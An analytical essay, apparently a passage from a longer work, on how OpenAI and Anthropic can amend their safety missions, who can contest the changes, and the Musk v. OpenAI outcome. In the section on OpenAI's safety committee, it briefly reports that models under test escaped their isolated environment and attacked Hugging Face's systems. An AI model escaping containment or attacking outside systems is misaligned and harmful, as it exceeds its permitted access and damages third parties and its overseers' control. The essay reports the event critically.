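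OpenAI replied that its mission would achieve little if it could not raise enough money to keep up, because AGI would then come from for-profit rivals with no charitable mission. It also said that a large shareholding would make the nonprofit one of the best-funded in history.

OpenAI's need for money was a good reason to adopt ordinary shares, but it did little to justify ending the nonprofit's control. In December 2024, OpenAI presented both changes as parts of one plan. It then adopted the shares but kept the nonprofit in control, and within eight months of the October deal the company was worth $852 billion. Investors evidently could accept a nonprofit that appoints the directors. It is harder to know whether they would also have accepted a general duty to put the mission first, since OpenAI didn't offer them ordinary shares on those terms.

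Jennings aimed to keep the safety mission ahead of profit, keep the nonprofit in control, and get the nonprofit fair treatment in money and access to technology. Her office announced that the deal ensured the "ongoing primacy" of the safety mission throughout OpenAI. That fairly describes the rule for safety decisions, but on other matters the PBC's directors balance the mission against other interests, including shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general gained a lot compared with the proposal they were negotiating against, which would have left them with almost no oversight of the business. But they accepted a narrower priority for the mission than it had under the 2019 structure, in return for specific promises, regular meetings and annual public reports.

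CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics quickly found gaps in the agreement. Much of the criticism concerned who would use the Foundation's powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

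Kolter testified in May 2026 that the Safety and Security Committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said that nobody at the company had resisted. Outsiders don't know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted, but his testimony is some evidence that the committee doesn't exist only for show.

The committee's reach is still unclear because OpenAI has not published the two documents that give it authority, a board resolution of September 2024 and a contract with the PBC. OpenAI has also not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, the phrase that determines when the mission comes first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken out of their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The company had taken about a week to realize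 that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier failures of the same kind, and found no sign that the committee had any staff of its own.

The critics also worry that if most of the Foundation's directors care mainly about the PBC, the appointment power protects them from investors such as Microsoft but does little for the mission. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. The report suggests that the directors had a reason to want the power whether or not they planned to use it for humanity's benefit, though a defense against Musk could still be good for the mission.

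### Who holds which power

The table combines the conditions, the certificate and Delaware's default rules. "Default" marks a threshold that OpenAI's unpublished documents might raise.

| Power | Holder | Vote needed | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the Foundation's directors | The Foundation's sitting directors | A majority, under the original bylaws | The attorneys general |
| Appoint or remove the PBC's directors | The Foundation's board, through Class N | A majority (default) | The attorneys general |
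| Remove the PBC's directors | The PBC's stockholders | Two-thirds, and no more than a third of the board in twelve months unless the Foundation takes part | Nobody outside the company, beyond their own investors |
| Reword the PBC's mission or safety rule | The PBC's board, its stockholders and the Foundation's board | A majority of each (default), after 21 days' notice | The attorneys general, for the Foundation's part |
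| Weaken Class N | The same three groups | The same | The same |
| Give up Class N | The Foundation's board | A majority (default) | The attorneys general |
| Reword the Foundation's own mission | The Foundation's board | A majority (default) | The attorneys general |
| Halt a model's release | The Safety and Security Committee | Unpublished | The Foundation's board and the attorneys general |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The PBC's nonemployee directors | Two-thirds, according to Schizer | The Foundation's board, which can replace them |
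| End California's memorandum | The Foundation and California's attorney general | Both, in writing | California's voters, for the attorney general's part |

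## Changing a mission without using an amendment clause

A formal amendment leaves a record because it needs a proposal, a vote and usually a filing. A company can often get much the same result without an amendment and with less notice. Different people can take over applying the mission, the company can describe the mission differently outside its certificate, or it can rewrite the policies that set out what the mission requires in practice. Someone who watches only the certificate will miss these changes.

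### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. That day, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

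The four directors had the legal power they needed because they were a majority of the six-member board, the nonprofit controlled the business, and investors had no say in choosing directors.

Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to take Altman back. The directors refused and hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay.

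The old board could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not stop the staff from leaving. Microsoft had the computers they would need to continue their work and already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. Many employees also stood to lose money from a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion. If the staff had left, the directors would have kept the nonprofit, its mission clause and little else, while the research continued at a company with no comparable duty to humanity.

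The New York Times reported that Toner had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. She had a point, because a charity that exists to make AGI go well doesn't have to keep its own business alive. But a collapse would have helped humanity only if it slowed or redirected the work, and Microsoft's offer made it likely that the work would continue there.

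The directors did win some concessions, as Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first and Altman accepted an investigation. According to OpenAI, the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the dispute had not been about product safety. Altman then rejoined the board. The crisis is therefore poor evidence that investors will overturn a safety decision, but better evidence that employees and a major supplier can together overturn a decision that legally belonged to the board. Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit had come under the effective control of its own subsidiary. Its letter cited "recent events", which probably included the crisis.

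Most of the people responsible for the mission were replaced during those five days, though nobody edited the mission itself. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports nine voting directors. Only two of them, Altman and D'Angelo, had been on the board when the crisis began. In 2024 the new board proposed ending the nonprofit's control, and in 2025 it approved the recapitalization. The old directors might have done the same, since they faced the same need for money.

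An outsider can detect this kind of change by comparing the lists of directors that US charities must include in their tax returns. It helps to record who chose each new director and which side of the dispute each departing director had taken.

### Empty seats at Anthropic

Control can also stay with the same people because the seats that would shift it remain empty. Anthropic's Trust gained its rights to elect directors in stages, and each time a long period passed before a director was announced.

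| The trustees could elect | From | Director announced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One director | Fall 2023 | Jay Kreps, May 2024 | Six to eight months |
| Two | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 | Ten months |
| Three, then a majority | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, February 2026 | Fifteen months |

For more than a year after the Trust could have held a majority on the board, directors elected by stockholders outnumbered those elected by the Trust. The Trust has no vote through a seat it hasn't filled.

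The delay may have innocent causes. The trustees work part-time, some of their own seats were empty, and good directors are hard to recruit. No evidence has emerged that anyone at Anthropic held the trustees back. But the trustees also change quickly. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) listed the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee in July 2026, but by late October he was missing from the list in the prospectus.

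A calendar that lists the date each right begins and the date someone fills the seat will show this. The calendar is easier to keep now that Anthropic is publicly traded, because US securities rules generally require a company to report a director's arrival or departure within four business days. Those rules don't cover trustees, so a vacancy among them may take longer to become public.

### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

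US charities describe their mission every year in a public tax return. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. He collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024.

| Return for | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | To develop digital intelligence so that it does the most good for "humanity as a whole", while "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; to help others build safe AI; to share plans openly |
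| 2018 and 2019 | OpenAI drops the passage about sharing its plans |
| 2020 | It drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | The mission becomes building general-purpose AI that benefits humanity, and OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 and 2023 | OpenAI adds a word, so that its AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |

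Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that every earlier return included the word "safely". Only two did, although all the others mentioned safe AI. The title also overstates the number of changes, since there were six wordings and therefore five changes.

OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024) shows that Altman signed the 2023 return, with the longer mission, on November 13, 2024. He signed the 2024 return, with the shorter one, on November 17, 2025, about three weeks after the recapitalization. Gioino quotes an OpenAI statement that it had "rephrased" the mission and that the new words served the same goal. That statement cannot explain why "safely" disappeared in 2025, because OpenAI published it in December 2024, almost eleven months before Altman signed the shorter version, and it described a change made in 2019.

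Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who drew attention to the deletion, argues in The Fletcher School's article that the deletion shows OpenAI putting profit ahead of safety. He also thinks it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. The PBC's safety rule partly addresses this concern, but it requires directors to judge safety questions by the mission alone, and the mission lets them decide how much safety is needed to benefit humanity.

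Deleting "safely" changed less than the headlines suggested. OpenAI had used the shorter sentence in its 2018 Charter, and Not For Private Gain quoted it from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation in April 2025. The new return therefore matches a mission clause that already lacked the word. The return's account of the year's work still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity". The loss of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is arguably more significant. That phrase had been in every return since 2016, and OpenAI dropped it within weeks of giving investors shares without a profit cap.

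Anyone can repeat Willison's method, which was to load the successive texts into software that highlights each edit. The method can miss recent changes, because the return for a given year may not appear until late in the following year. It also doesn't cover OpenAI's for-profit company, because only the Foundation files a return that the public can read.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

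In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to individual agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first.

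On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* under Altman's name (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman keeps the mission sentence but leaves out the promise and the fiduciary duty, and does not mention the Charter. The closest he comes to the promise is saying that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which OpenAI could do while still competing.

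Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That goes a little beyond the evidence. OpenAI's new principles don't repeat the promise to step aside, but the company had not withdrawn it, and the Charter containing it was still on OpenAI's website in late June. Altman pledges in the new principles to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change, but he gives no reason for the omission.

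The promise had become much harder for OpenAI to keep than it was in 2018, when the company had no products to give up and no rival comparable to Anthropic. Desmarais notes that Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-conscious company, had reached a valuation on a par with OpenAI's that month.

The Charter had also lost legal support that few readers knew about. Aestas, LLC's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), the contract for a company within OpenAI's for-profit structure, ranked the Charter's principles and the mission above profit. The safety rule in the PBC's certificate, as the California Attorney General's memorandum describes it, refers only to the mission. The Charter's text has not changed, but it is now only a statement on a website unless an unpublished document restores that support.

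To catch a change like this, an outsider has to list every promise in the old document, see whether each one is still in the new document, and then check any contract that referred to the old document.

### Anthropic's safety policy before and after 2026

Anthropic's mission clause does not specify how safe a model must be before the company trains or releases it. That standard is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advanced faster than the company's safety procedures, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if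 another developer had reached the same danger point without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that the company cannot commit to the industry standard on its own.

| Matter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Don't train or deploy | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
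| Protections for more capable models | Required safeguards at each level | A strong argument that risk is low, as a recommendation to all developers |
| Anthropic's future safety work | Requirements tied to capability | A published roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

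The first promise to delay applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a competitor whose safeguards are weak, although the commercial pressure to press ahead would be intense. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, but this is not a commitment the public can hold it to.

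The definition of "highly capable" has changed too. In February a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required either models that could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration in AI progress that probably came from automated research. If AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, that would not count as acceleration. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which is difficult to define. That may well be right, but the change shows that the company can alter the scope of a promise without rewording it.

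Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees therefore had a right to advise on the rewrite but not to veto it, though they may also have had influence through the directors they elected.

The new policy does give the trustees a different kind of veto. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as an additional oversight commitment. Since late April, the trustees have also been able to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. These are significant gains, but only the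 policy itself protects them, so the board could remove them after consulting the trustees.

Anthropic had always called the policy a "living document", and it is hard to write good rules for models that do not yet exist. It justifies the rewrite by arguing that a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

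In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. He adds that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense of the rewrite on LessWrong, acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast" and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that employees had told him this more than a dozen times and had said he should hold Anthropic to it. If his account is accurate, some employees were presenting the policy as a promise and inviting others to rely on it.

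Policy changes are the easiest to follow, because Anthropic keeps old versions online and logs each revision. For most recent updates, it also publishes a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Its list of versions has no marked-up copy for 3.0, the largest change, so readers have to compare the texts themselves. They can start with the verbs, checking whether a commitment such as "will not" has been replaced by a phrase such as "aspire to", which doesn't commit the company to act.

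### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI provided for the same problem a year earlier. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the December 2023 policy that sets safeguards for its most dangerous models. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It also promised not to meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

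For people who first relied on the policy after April 2025, the clause is an exception within the promise, like A's "unless my partners call me back". People who relied on the 2023 version were left with a weaker promise than the original. The clause's conditions make the exception narrower than it first appears, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

### Telling an update from a retreat

Policies have to change as evidence does, so a revision is not in itself a sign of bad faith. One way to tell an update from a retreat is to ask whether the stated reason concerns the promisee's interests or the company's position. If A stops checking B's back door every hour because B's new alarm covers it, A has updated the arrangement. Stopping because the partnership is losing business would be a retreat, however badly the partnership needs the money. Even an update isn't a release, because A made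 the decision rather than B.

The table applies this test to the cases above and to some smaller revisions from Anthropic's changelog.

| Change | Reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves from testing every three months to every six (2024) | Frequent deadlines crowded out better testing | Update, though Anthropic had just missed a deadline by three days |
| Anthropic stops promising to define tests for the next safety level in advance (March 2025) | The promise added unnecessary complexity | Unclear, because simpler rules certainly help the company and may not help the public |
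| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard (May 2025) | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers did not depend on theft | Update, if the reason is sincere |
| OpenAI removes "safely" from its tax return (2025) | None that fits the date | Not shown to be an update |
| OpenAI omits the promise to stop competing (2026) | None | Not shown to be an update |
| Anthropic makes its promises to delay depend on competitors (2026) | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Mixed |

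Companies write their own reasons for policy changes, so it is useful to check those reasons against the timing. The insider exclusion took effect on May 14, 2025, and eight days later Anthropic announced the first model it was releasing under that standard. The technical reason for the exclusion may be sound, but the company also had an interest in an easier standard that month.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is the hardest to classify because its argument ties the public's interests to the company's position. Anthropic argues that if it keeps its commitment, it will lose that position to rivals that would not protect the public. This is a reason about the public's safety only if the public is better off with Anthropic in that position, and Anthropic is a biased judge of that. Every AI company can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

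Two features of the rewrite count in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic must match its rivals if all of them have strong safeguards, so competitors' behavior can tighten its obligations as well as loosen them. It also needs the Trust's approval when it relies heavily on other companies' risks to justify its own. But Anthropic gave up the firmer commitment before the situation it feared had arisen, and the public lost protection in the case where a careless rival is as advanced as Anthropic. In that case, the rewrite is closer to a retreat than an update, unless Anthropic can show that staying at the frontier makes a catastrophe less likely.

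## Who can challenge a change, and what happened when they tried

Someone who sues a company for retreating from its mission must first show *standing*, the legal right to bring the case. If nobody outside the company has standing, insiders who agree with one another can set a duty aside even when the law forbids it, because nobody who objects can sue. In the house-guarding example, A would have little to fear if only A's own partners could sue over the empty house.

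### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Delaware's public benefit corporation law lets only stockholders sue over whether directors have balanced profit, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, they must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

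Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, so $2 million bought about 24,100 of them. Going public therefore made a lawsuit much easier to bring. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

| Company | Holding needed to sue | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 (private) | 2% of the shares | $19 billion |
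| Anthropic at its offering price (listed) | About 24,100 shares | $2 million |
| OpenAI's PBC at its June 2026 valuation (private) | 2% of the shares | $17 billion |

Without the special rule for listed companies, an Anthropic shareholder would have needed about 360 million shares, worth roughly $30 billion, to sue. None of the seven co-founders would have had enough shares alone, since each owns less than 1.5% of the company.

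The $2 million test applies on the day the suit begins, so the number of shares needed depends on that day's price. At the November 20 closing price of $88.91 reported by Zinner, about 22,500 shares were enough. Stockholders can also pool their holdings, so a thousand people with $2,000 of stock each would qualify. The shares don't need to carry voting rights, so Amazon and Google could sue over a decision on which their stock gave them no vote.

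An advocacy group could buy enough stock to sue, but it would normally have to buy the stock before the decision it wants to challenge. Delaware applies this rule to derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf.

Winning would be much harder than getting into court. Besides the lenient test for balancing, section 365 provides that owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance properly has not acted disloyally or in bad faith under Delaware's rules on shielding directors from damages. A successful plaintiff might therefore get a court order but no money from the directors.

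A stockholder who objects to a new mission clause would have to challenge the board's decision to propose it, because a court would judge later decisions by the new clause.

A stockholder could also sue under section 367 because the company had given up too much profit for safety, so the section does not favor the mission. An investor who lost money because a model was delayed may have more reason to pay lawyers than one who thinks a release was reckless.

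### Who can enforce Anthropic's Trust

The Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so enforcement falls to the company and to groups of long-standing stockholders. Morley and colleagues do not say how much stock such a group must hold or for how long. It is unclear whether the terms changed when the company went public.

The company is an awkward enforcer because it acts through its board. If the trustees neglected the mission, the directors they elected would have to back a lawsuit against people who could remove them. The stockholder groups are more independent of the trustees, but the founders are among the longest-standing stockholders, and people who bought shares in November 2026 may have to wait before they count. The Trust's purpose also includes profit, so stockholders could accuse the trustees of being too cautious as well as too lax.

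Enforcing the trust agreement also cannot prevent a valid override. If stockholders replaced the trustees by following the procedure in the agreement, nobody would have broken it. The trustees could presumably sue if the company skipped a step, for example by denying Class T a separate vote it was entitled to.

### Attorneys general and the public

The state attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring also had standing to challenge it in court. In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, Lovely quotes the law professor Michael Dorff, who said this standing is ordinary because a statute grants it. Dorff thought it was unusual, though, that an attorney general "might actually do something".

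The attorneys general probably have no comparable power over Anthropic's mission clause, because Anthropic has never been a charity and Delaware's purpose-trust statute allows trusts for non-charitable aims.

Members of the public generally can't sue in either case. A PBC's directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. California allowed only its attorney general to enforce a charitable trust until 1964, when the state's supreme court let people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as its trustees, sue too. The court wanted to supplement the attorney general's limited capacity for enforcement without exposing charities to harassing lawsuits from the public. A special interest is hard to show when the mission is to benefit all of humanity, because everyone has the same interest.

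A private person can ask California's attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as a "relator". Elon Musk tried this against OpenAI, and when it failed he had to rely on his standing as a donor.

### What Musk claimed

Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a federal court in California in August 2024. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He said he gave the money on the conditions that OpenAI would make its technology open source and remain a nonprofit. He accused the defendants of breaking both conditions by turning OpenAI into a closed, profit-making business, and accused Microsoft of helping them.

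By the end of 2025 he had narrowed the first phase of the case to the claims below. Unjust enrichment means unjustly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. Constructive fraud is a breach of a duty of trust that misleads a person who relies on it.

| Claim | Against | Ruling in January 2026 | Result in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Could go to trial | Too late |
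| Unjust enrichment | The same defendants | Could go to trial | Too late |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | The same defendants | Could go to trial | Not part of the verdict |
| Aiding a breach of fiduciary duty | Microsoft | Could go to trial | The jury did not reach it |
| Interference with a contract, and unjust enrichment | Microsoft | Judge ruled for Microsoft | None |

OpenAI called Musk's lawsuit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The company also argued that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival business.

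### The rulings before trial

Musk first asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block the restructuring while the case went on, and she refused in March 2025. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she considered it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which was not enough for an emergency order. But she said that if they had, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip" toward Musk (Fortune, 2025). She offered an early trial on that claim because of the public interest in preventing an unlawful conversion.

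In April the California attorney general's office turned down a request by Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who worked for him, to sue on the state's behalf. One reason the office gave, in a letter quoted by MLex (*California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI*, 2025), was that Musk appeared to want "the charitable assets for his own use". A relator, the private party who sues for the state, normally has no personal stake in the outcome. Musk's lawyer replied that the state had misunderstood Musk's bid for OpenAI, and that Musk wanted to buy it only if it abandoned nonprofit control. In June the office declined to reconsider (MLex, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025).

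OpenAI then argued that a donor has no standing to sue. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in January 2026, in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She held that Musk could sue as a *settlor*, a person who puts property into a trust, and also because a settlor has a special interest in how the trust is run. She relied on a 2005 California case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The donor said the university had failed to appoint a qualified person, and the court allowed the donor to enforce the terms of the gift.

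OpenAI's second objection to Musk's standing was that he had given up any legal interest in the money by sending it through another nonprofit and through donor-advised funds. Such funds let a donor take a tax deduction immediately and recommend later which charity gets the money, but the funds own the money and don't have to follow the donor's advice. The judge disagreed with OpenAI because Musk had kept a right to advise and had used it to recommend OpenAI, and the funds had followed his advice. She worried that the opposite rule would leave many charitable trusts with no one to enforce them.

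Whether Musk's gifts created a trust depended on their terms. A gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were for its general purposes, while Musk said his two conditions created a trust. The judge found enough evidence on each side for a trial.

Some of that evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In September 2017, Musk told the other founders he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman reassured him. In November, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to staying a nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The notes are good evidence that Brockman was thinking about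 a conversion while he was reassuring Musk, but weaker evidence that Musk's earlier donations carried a binding condition.

### The trial and the question of timing

California law gave Musk three years to bring the charitable-trust claim. He sued in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong before August 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment was shorter under one of his legal theories.

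According to the summary judgment order, Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that OpenAI was swindling him. Altman sent him proposed terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI.

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he learned the full extent only in 2023. No evidence suggested that Altman had told him the size of the profit cap, which was above $250 billion, or that the nonprofit had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the new company. Altman had instead told him that investors "should never expect a profit".

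The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took three weeks in Oakland and ended on May 18, 2026. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and stopped at the first question on their form. They decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that they found he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021.

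The verdict was only advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed both claims as untimely. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reports that Musk called the result a "technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that Musk would have a hard time on appeal, according to Fortune (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn a finding about what someone knew and when. No decision on an appeal has been reported.

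### What the verdict settles

OpenAI won on timing alone, so the verdict leaves open whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke its terms, and whether the 2025 recapitalization was consistent with the mission. The University of Western Australia article *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes such a verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose". OpenAI can fairly say that it won the case, but not that a court approved what it did with its mission.

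The verdict shows how hard it is to challenge a mission that changes gradually. OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, gave Microsoft wider rights in several later deals, and removed the profit caps in 2025. A donor who sues at the first step may not yet have evidence of serious harm, but by the last step the time limit for suing may have expired years earlier. For anyone who hopes to enforce a mission in court, that time limit may start with the first public announcement of a new structure.

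The ruling on standing may help future donors, but only those who gave money for a specific purpose. Anthropic's investors could not use it because they bought shares and made no charitable gift. The ruling is also one trial judge's decision, so other courts need not follow it, and an appeal could reopen the question.

A win for Musk would have enforced only the conditions on open source and nonprofit status that he said he had attached to his donations. The court heard him because he was a donor, and he had no right to speak for humanity. He was in the position of the friend in Hart's example, who receives the promise. Humanity was in the position of the friend's mother, who was meant to benefit from it, and still could not sue.

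### What the petitions achieved

Anyone can petition an attorney general, even without legal standing, but the attorney general doesn't have to act, and petitioners usually have no right to appeal.

Several groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. In December 2024, OpenAI's competitor Meta urged him to stop the conversion. According to The Markup (2025), Meta warned that other startups might copy OpenAI and enjoy a nonprofit's tax advantages until they began making money. The coalition's petition and Not For Private Gain's open letter, whose backers included former OpenAI employees, followed in April 2025.

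The petitioners deserve some of the credit for OpenAI's decision in May to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI mentioned civic leaders, and the reversal came within weeks of the coalition's petition. In practice, the petition also obliged OpenAI to explain itself in a written reply, and the reply's promises about the nonprofit's powers reappeared in the October terms.

But Delaware's review was already six months old when the coalition wrote to Bonta, so the petitioners did not start the process. Musk's lawsuit may also have helped, since a judge had just said she might favor him if he could prove a trust. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much each pressure contributed.

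The petitioners also won only part of what they wanted, because the restructuring went ahead and the mission lost its general priority over profit. Although they had no standing, they still got more of what they asked for than Musk, who had it, because officials with standing were already interested.

That route depends on the officials remaining interested. In June 2026 an expert told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the October agreement. California's attorney general would then help decide on the change, and the petitioners would again have to rely on letters.

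### Who can change the mission and who can contest it

The table compares the two powers at each company. For votes that have not been published, it assumes Delaware's default rules.

| Change | Who can make it | Who can contest it | Are they the same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rewords its mission clause | The board and the Founder LLC | Stockholders with $2 million of shares, if the board failed to balance | **Partly.** The founders can do both, while outside stockholders can only contest |
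| Anthropic rewrites the Trust | Not established; the founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The company and long-standing stockholders, if someone breaks the trust agreement | **Largely.** The founders run the company and are long-standing stockholders |
| Anthropic rewrites its safety policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | Stockholders with $2 million of shares, if the board failed to balance | **Partly.** Directors who own enough stock could do both |
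| OpenAI's PBC rewords its mission | The PBC's board, its stockholders and the Foundation's board | The attorneys general, and holders of 2% of the PBC's shares | **Partly.** The Foundation and Microsoft each own enough to sue, but the attorneys general are separate |
| The OpenAI Foundation rewords its own mission | The Foundation's board | The attorneys general, and perhaps donors who gave for a specific purpose | **No**, unless a director is also such a donor |
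| OpenAI and California loosen their 2025 agreement | The Foundation and California's attorney general | Delaware's attorney general, if the change affects Delaware's own conditions | **Partly.** California's attorney general is no longer a challenger, having agreed to the change |

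## Judging whether an amendment releases the lab from its promise

The law settles who can amend a mission and who can contest the amendment. It does not settle whether the company still owes humanity what it owed before. The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The mission is a promise to humanity.
2. Only the promisee, or an agent whom the promisee has authorized, can release a promisor.
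3. The stockholders, founders, trustees and directors who adopt an amendment are neither humanity nor its authorized agents.
4. Therefore their amendment does not release the company.

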